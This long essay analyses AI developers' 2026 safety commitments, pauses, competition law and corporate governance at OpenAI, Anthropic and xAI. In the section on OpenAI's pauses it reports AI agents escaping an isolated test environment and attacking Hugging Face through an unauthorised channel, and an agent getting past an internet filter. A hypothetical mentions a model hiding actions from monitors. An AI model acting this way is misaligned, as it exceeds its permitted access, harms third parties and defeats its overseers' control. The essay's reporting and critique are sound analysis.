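Anthropic had already weakened other parts of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. By then it had described in general terms which abilities would require the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning signs it had promised. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Obsolete found that the company's main list of changes did not mention dropping the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

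The larger change came in version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" only while it is ahead of its competitors. The delay ends when the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or when it no longer has a lead. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

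Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its rivals and discovers that a new model hides some of its actions from the people monitoring it, a problem that will take five months to fix. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have waited five months. Under the 2026 policy, it can go ahead after about two, with the problem unsolved. If it were level with its rivals, it would not have to wait at all. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are only a few months apart, so the promised delay could seldom last longer than that. Anthropic also estimates its own lead, and outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

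Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and the world could be less safe as a result. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrates this kind of reasoning with rough numbers. If you think things have an 80% chance of going well if you develop AI quickly, and only a 60% chance if anyone else does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. This argument is serious and does not depend on profit, but the head of every AI company can believe it about their own company. If Arden and Birch each think they are the safer developer, both will race and believe they are right to do so.

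The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* describes the change as Anthropic "abandoning its experiment" in voluntary self-government. The essay calls for Anthropic to stop building larger models and campaign for a general pause, but argues that stopping because of the old policy would be a mistake, because rivals and officials would see a company that had taken itself out of the race by accident and wanted to hold everyone else back. On this view, Anthropic will do what it thinks is right at the time, and the public has to decide how far to trust its judgment. Other critics object that the reports the new policy relies on inform outsiders but do not stop the company from training more powerful models.

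The revision does not undermine Karnofsky's hope that lawmakers would build on such policies, because that hope does not depend on any company's promise being unbreakable. Readers who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause have lost more. Anthropic at least announced the change before a crisis forced it to choose, which is better than breaking the promise in secret.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

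OpenAI had allowed for competition in its own policy ten months earlier. In its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also publicly announce the adjustment, determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

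The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves less when people can easily avoid it by using another company's model. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from Birch's model, Arden protects few people by refusing to give them. Anthropic accepted similar reasoning in its 2024 revision, which allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

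The conditions make the clause stricter than a simple right to match rivals' lower standards, but they still leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own to 70% and still be more protective. Attackers would then have a second weak model to try, and it might let through requests that the rival's model blocks. OpenAI also decides whether each condition is met. The duty to announce an adjustment is probably the most useful part, because critics could then examine the decision, and rivals could not quietly treat OpenAI's lower standard as normal.

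Karnofsky recommended an escape clause of roughly this kind for early promises. In the two-company game, each company promises to keep its limit as long as the other does. That can sustain cooperation, because each knows that if it drops its limit, the other will too. The clause works less well with ten companies, since a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

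Despite these clauses, several companies slowed down in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to Axios.

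Another pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

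OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the flagship model it had launched in early September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the new model had done worse in safety tests and that the decision came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference. Withholding a finished model then was a visible sacrifice, although OpenAI could still sell the older Astra.

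All three decisions followed an incident or a bad test result. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI could expect lawsuits and official inquiries, so it had strong reasons to pause even if it cared only about profit. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop for a while when something goes badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop over a danger nobody outside the company had noticed.

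Outsiders can check some of these decisions more easily than others. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI uses it internally. Training takes place in private data centres, so the public learned of the pauses mainly from the company. The September pause covered only the most capable models, so OpenAI could keep working on weaker ones.

### Anthropic's delay

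On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

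If this account is right, the delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic slowed down before anything forced it to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical employees had already left the teams that build models to work on safety and security, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal.

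Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leads are so short. It would be half of a three-month lead. But smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). A delay can therefore set a company back considerably while giving the rest of the world very little extra time. The estimate does not cover the benefit of better security, which was one of the delay's main purposes.

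Anthropic also kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for a slower pace, and updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It had paused the general release of some newer models until it was better at detecting misuse, and it delayed full internal use of one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly".

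The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. The best outside evidence may be the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors there that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights. A false statement in the prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

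Limits are more likely to survive competition if investors reward caution, because a company then loses less by keeping them. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced a training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that same day, which forces some funds to buy them. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

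### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other new limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. That danger is growing. METR examined Anthropic's work from inside the company from August to October and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

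Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The effect is larger than that of the six-week delay because the wait applies to each new model. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges from a model of events that have never happened.

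The rule exempts research on safety, alignment and security, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Even genuine safety work could make later models more capable. For example, an engineer might use the new model during the 14 days to make safety tests run twice as fast, and the same code might later speed up the training of the next model. Older models can still help with every kind of research during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has not committed to keeping or publishing a log of which projects use the new model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company follows the rule. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and Reuters saw the gap between that and Anthropic's 14 days as a sign of competitive pressure.

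### Models with restricted functions

A company can also sell most of a model's capabilities and hold back the dangerous ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model "Critical" for cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

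Anthropic went further with an earlier model. In April 2026 it said that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic lost more from those four months than it has so far from the six-week delay. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, so restricting a model does not guarantee that others can't use it.

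Restricting what customers can do with a model costs a company less than withholding the model altogether, because a bank that wants help with its accounts has no reason to avoid a model that refuses to attack power stations. Restrictions are therefore more likely to survive competition. Outsiders can also test them by sending the model forbidden requests. But restrictions on customers do not limit what a model might do inside the company that built it, and the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own tests.

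### Calls for a joint slowdown

If a company loses by slowing down alone, the obvious remedy is for companies to slow down together. Amodei called for this on 12 September 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In addition to outside evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. He also wanted those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states, chiefly China.

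Within nine hours, the heads of three rival developers had endorsed the essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Sam Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and that Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported a deliberate pace. Two days later, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. He said progress would remain fast but should be slower than it could be, and that companies should first do what they could on their own.

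None of the four had agreed to a number or a date. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture. Both then slowed down to some extent, which partly answers him. Google is a less encouraging example. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had endorsed the essay. Google had not promised a pause, so it broke no promise, but it did not hold back releases in response to its rivals' restraint.

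On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed a shared level of capability until they could monitor their models better. He proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower figures meaning better prediction. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know which ones, and he did not propose that range as the limit.

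A shared measure of capability would help, because an agreement cannot last unless companies can tell when someone has broken it. But developers test on different data, so their figures are not comparable, and outsiders cannot check results that depend on OpenAI's private code. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Pachocki accepts that developers would need to combine several measures.

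Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve. They argued that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the terms of the game, both companies would be expected to keep their limits without a fine for dropping them.

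China is the rival outside the agreement. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and he estimates that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. He thinks a treaty against narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as biological weapons, is the easiest to reach, and a limit on self-improving AI is the hardest. But he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)).

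Lifland thinks this is too little. He expects making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

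Some members of the public also want more than a slower pace. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in November to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Careful companies gain less from their reputation if they attract as much anger as careless ones, although the protesters might reply that pressure made Anthropic slow down.

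### Competition law

Rival companies that agree to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. Such agreements are hard to defend on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the statute does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

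How much an agreement restricts competition depends largely on what the companies agree to do. If they adopt the same test for biological risks, each can still decide when to release its model, so the agreement restricts competition very little. If they all promise to postpone training until January, customers wait longer for better products, and the agreement looks much more like a limit on output. Pachocki's shared ceiling is closer to a promise to postpone training. Enforcing it would make matters worse, because the companies would need to know one another's training plans and punish any that exceeded the ceiling, as members of a cartel do.

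Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as pausing its own training or admitting evaluators. A company may also lawfully slow down because it sees a rival doing so, as long as the two have not agreed to it. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, because US courts protect lobbying from antitrust claims even when the proposed law would reduce competition.

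European law is somewhat more flexible. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty permits some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress, if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit and the restriction is indispensable. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to train AI models more slowly.

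## Whether a company's legal form holds it to its mission

A company's legal form is harder to change than a limit its managers set themselves, and it determines who chooses the directors, what the directors must consider and who can sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and each lets a separate body choose some or all of its directors. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up the status.

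### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Section 365 of the state's company law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. If a board could release a model now and earn $3 billion, or spend three months on safeguards and earn $2 billion, a court could accept either choice as a balance. The law therefore allows the board to give up $1 billion for the safeguards but does not require it to.

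The public benefit a company names can be modest. Section 362 defines it as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people or interests other than the shareholders, so a developer could name reducing harm from its own chatbots as its benefit. Its directors would then satisfy the law by meeting the harm-avoidance standard, without sharing any gains with the public.

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law allows only shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit against the company's mission. Someone without shares who fears a man-made epidemic cannot sue under it. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. When investors valued the unlisted OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion. Anthropic's stock market listing in November lowered its threshold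 to $2 million, which many investment funds can meet. But most funds buy shares to make money, so they are more likely to complain that a company is too cautious.

A shareholder who sued would probably lose. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, they have done their duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" their decision. Owning shares is not by itself a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith. This matters because Delaware companies can protect their directors from paying damages for honest mistakes.

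Directors must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and it need not publish the report or have anyone check it.

There is little research on enforcement. Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and courts have ruled on how directors balance profit and mission too rarely for anyone to calculate a meaningful rate. The law professor Haskell Murray studied early benefit corporations in states that required an annual report, and found in 2015 that fewer than a tenth had produced one. The lack of lawsuits might mean that directors take the duty seriously, but the limits on who can sue would explain it equally well.

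The form probably matters most when someone tries to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Musk's 2022 offer, because it was so far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. For example, if a careless rival offered $120 a share for an AI developer with this form whose shares traded at $80, the board could refuse on safety grounds.

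### How xAI dropped its status

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware once required holders of two-thirds of the shares to agree, but it repealed that rule in 2020. Now the board proposes the change and an ordinary majority of the voting shares can approve it, unless the charter requires a larger one.

xAI left under Nevada law. Musk had set it up there as a public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, the year in which Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI had no outside body like Anthropic's trust, so it lost little more than a duty that hardly anyone could enforce. But the change also shows how easily a company can drop the duty when its owners agree.

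SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the listing concentrated power with Musk. If xAI could profit from a dangerous version of its chatbot, Grok, Musk could stop it, and regulators and courts could apply ordinary law, but no group inside the company has the job of overruling him on the public's behalf. When Grok produced sexual images of real people, outside pressure forced the company to make changes.

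### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It later created a for-profit company to raise money, but the non-profit's directors remained in control and had no duty to increase profits. In November 2023 they fired Sam Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence.

Sam Altman was back as OpenAI's CEO within five days of being fired. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and from venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares in the company. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

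OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not make employees stay. Without its researchers, the company could have done little for its mission and would have lost most of its value to investors. Employees who own shares have a strong reason to resist a decision that might make those shares worthless, even if they joined because of the mission.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, studied companies in which people who answer to nobody can override profit-seeking investors for the sake of a mission. They found only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence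 of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever gave the distributor a permanent right to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors' decision caused trouble for investors and left the directors further from their own goal.

The usual criticism of such directors is that they will do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. After OpenAI's directors fired Altman, he got his job back, the directors most worried about safety left the board, and several safety-minded researchers eventually went elsewhere. The firing may not have caused all this. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, and the outcome might have been different if the directors had explained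 themselves better. The evidence is limited to two failures. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%, but the Foundation controls the company through its power to appoint every director.

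The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan and agreed, on several conditions, not to challenge it in court. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety and security committee can demand further safeguards or stop the release of a model, even if the model falls below OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI must also give notice before making significant changes to its governance.

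These conditions are much stricter than the statute. A director who approves a dangerous release cannot defend it as a reasonable balance of interests, because the conditions leave no competing interests to weigh in safety decisions. Public officials enforce the conditions, and they do not need to own 2% of the company to do so.

The weakness is that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. The conditions required that, within a year, the foundation have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. Two directors can raise concerns but cannot outvote the rest. Fried doubts that the present directors are any more constrained than those of 2023, although he thinks they are unlikely to do anything drastic soon. He also suspects that if OpenAI's structure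 lowers its price in a future listing, the company may ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

A private lawsuit by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, has not settled whether the company betrayed its mission. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring. In May 2026 a jury advised that he had sued too late, since the law allows three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that Musk planned to appeal.

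The court therefore did not decide whether the leaders of a charity may turn it into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Musk was an awkward representative of the public's interest because he owned a competitor, as OpenAI's lawyers pointed out to the jury. But few people have both the legal standing and the money to bring such a case, so most of the public that OpenAI says it serves can realistically rely only on the attorneys general to hold it to its mission.

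### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, all former OpenAI employees, designed their company's structure from scratch. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove certain directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits, so they lose no money if caution lowers the share price.

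The trust gained power gradually. In December 2023 it had chosen one of five directors, and a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had chosen three. The trust still cannot do so, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It can act only through the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This makes a sudden firing like Altman's less likely, although Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted about the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine something similar at Anthropic.

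Anthropic's filings describe the trust as electing a majority of the board, but the trust does not fully control that majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises Associated Press reporting, describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Because the trust elects a majority, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

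The founders also control the shareholders' vote. A new company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide who fills the three shareholder seats. The founders also own ordinary shares, so outside investors have less than 49.9% of the votes.

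The trust is not permanent either. Its lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, as a safeguard for their interests, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and had not published the details. After the listing, insiders matter most. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through another class of stock, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges carrying more votes.

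Fried and Reiter think the arrangement is workable because investors can remove the trustees. Trustees who know this will probably push the company towards caution without risking its collapse. The sceptics argue that a trust that gives way whenever investors object cannot stop the decisions that matter most. Both could be right, since a trust like this might win a three-month delay that costs 2% of the year's revenue and still lose an argument over abandoning the company's best-selling model.

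### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus defines its purpose as developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity" and mentions this "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The prospectus also includes the warning "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Still, investors who rely on the purpose have little to hold the company to.

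Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and may delay or abandon business opportunities. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* adds that Anthropic's structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors or for anyone to force a merger, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

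These warnings largely resolve Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money. They also help the directors legally, since shareholders who object to a costly delay will find it hard to claim they weren't warned.

But a company that is allowed to sacrifice profit does not have to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. Dario Amodei has called for limits on the speed of the same process. The prospectus does not state how much Anthropic spends on safety work, but the company said in September that such work used about 6% of its research computing during a sample week in July, according to the Hindustan Times.

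### What money does to these powers

A dissatisfied fund manager cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but the company still has to pay its bills. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year. At the end of June the company also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the cloud bills for two to three years. Anthropic can therefore afford to hold a model back for months, but if it withheld its best models for years, it would need to raise money from investors who wanted it to release them.

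The founders also have a personal interest in the share price. Each holds between 241 million and 246 million shares, counting some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A $10 rise in the price would make each about $2.4 billion richer. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but a founder who keeps the promise would still gain nearly $500 million. The rest would go to charity, and a founder could sincerely believe that a higher share price does more good than another month of testing.

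Employees also have a financial stake, and they can leave. A researcher who expects her shares to pay for a house may resent a delay that halves their value, and competitors would gladly hire her. The threat of departures worked against OpenAI's board in 2023. But staff who joined Anthropic because of its mission might leave if it abandoned that mission. A board considering whether to give up money for its mission has to guess which group is larger.

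### A profitable breach

Suppose a company's new model would earn $10 billion in its first year. The company's biologists report that the model would help untrained people make a dangerous virus, but the chief executive decides their test was poor and orders the release.

At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee could block the release without asking the company's board. If the committee did nothing, the foundation could replace the directors, and an attorney general could intervene if OpenAI broke the agreed conditions. But the foundation's directors would be judging a decision by a chief executive they had worked with for years, and in most cases their own company's board would already have discussed it. An attorney general's office would probably learn of the problem only if someone told it.

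At Anthropic, the board could stop the release, but the trust could not order the board to. If the three directors the trust elects voted against the release and the three the founders elect voted for it, the seventh director would decide, and the trust could not replace that director without the nominating committee's consent. If the investors wanted the release and the founders did not, the investors could do little except sell their shares. The structure therefore protects the mission much better against investors than against the founders.

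A good argument for founder control is that the people in charge helped to write the mission and have sometimes made sacrifices for it, as when they held back Mythos. Seven people are also harder to capture than one. But nobody outside the company chose them, and a founder who came to believe that moving faster was safer could take the company in that direction with the support of three others.

When most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust will then be much more powerful, but it will have to use that power without the people who created it. Mowshowitz worries that the trustees look like a good corporate board and not like experts in AI safety. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.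 Two well-known AI start-ups, founded by former OpenAI leaders Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, have not adopted a similar structure.

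## What outside auditors and laws add to a promise

The strongest protections for OpenAI's mission are conditions that two attorneys general can enforce. Most AI companies' promises have no such enforcer. The outside checks range from a set of royal principles that no company signed to European rules that let officials fine a developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The Dumfries House Principles

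On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. He had brought industry leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions on the wording. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the launch. Freedom Bunker reports that the companies helped draft the principles but none formally signed them. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* describes the firms as agreeing on them, though, and royal sources count the companies' help with drafting and their attendance as voluntary support.

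The foundation's aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), and no company has to report on what it does. Most of the principles, such as the call to share AI's benefits and burdens fairly, are too general to break. Under a more specific one, humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or liberty, and a ceremonial sign-off does not count. When journalists asked Amodei about the strike in Iran, he said a human had made the final decision. Under this principle, it would also matter whether that person had the time and information to refuse.

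A company that ignores the principles loses little beyond some goodwill. The principles may be more useful as a draft for governments to work from. According to the text, limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

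### The White House accord

President Trump posted the accord of 29 September online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It is the same one-page document as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not AI far more capable than people. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence".

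Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four points at length. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems;
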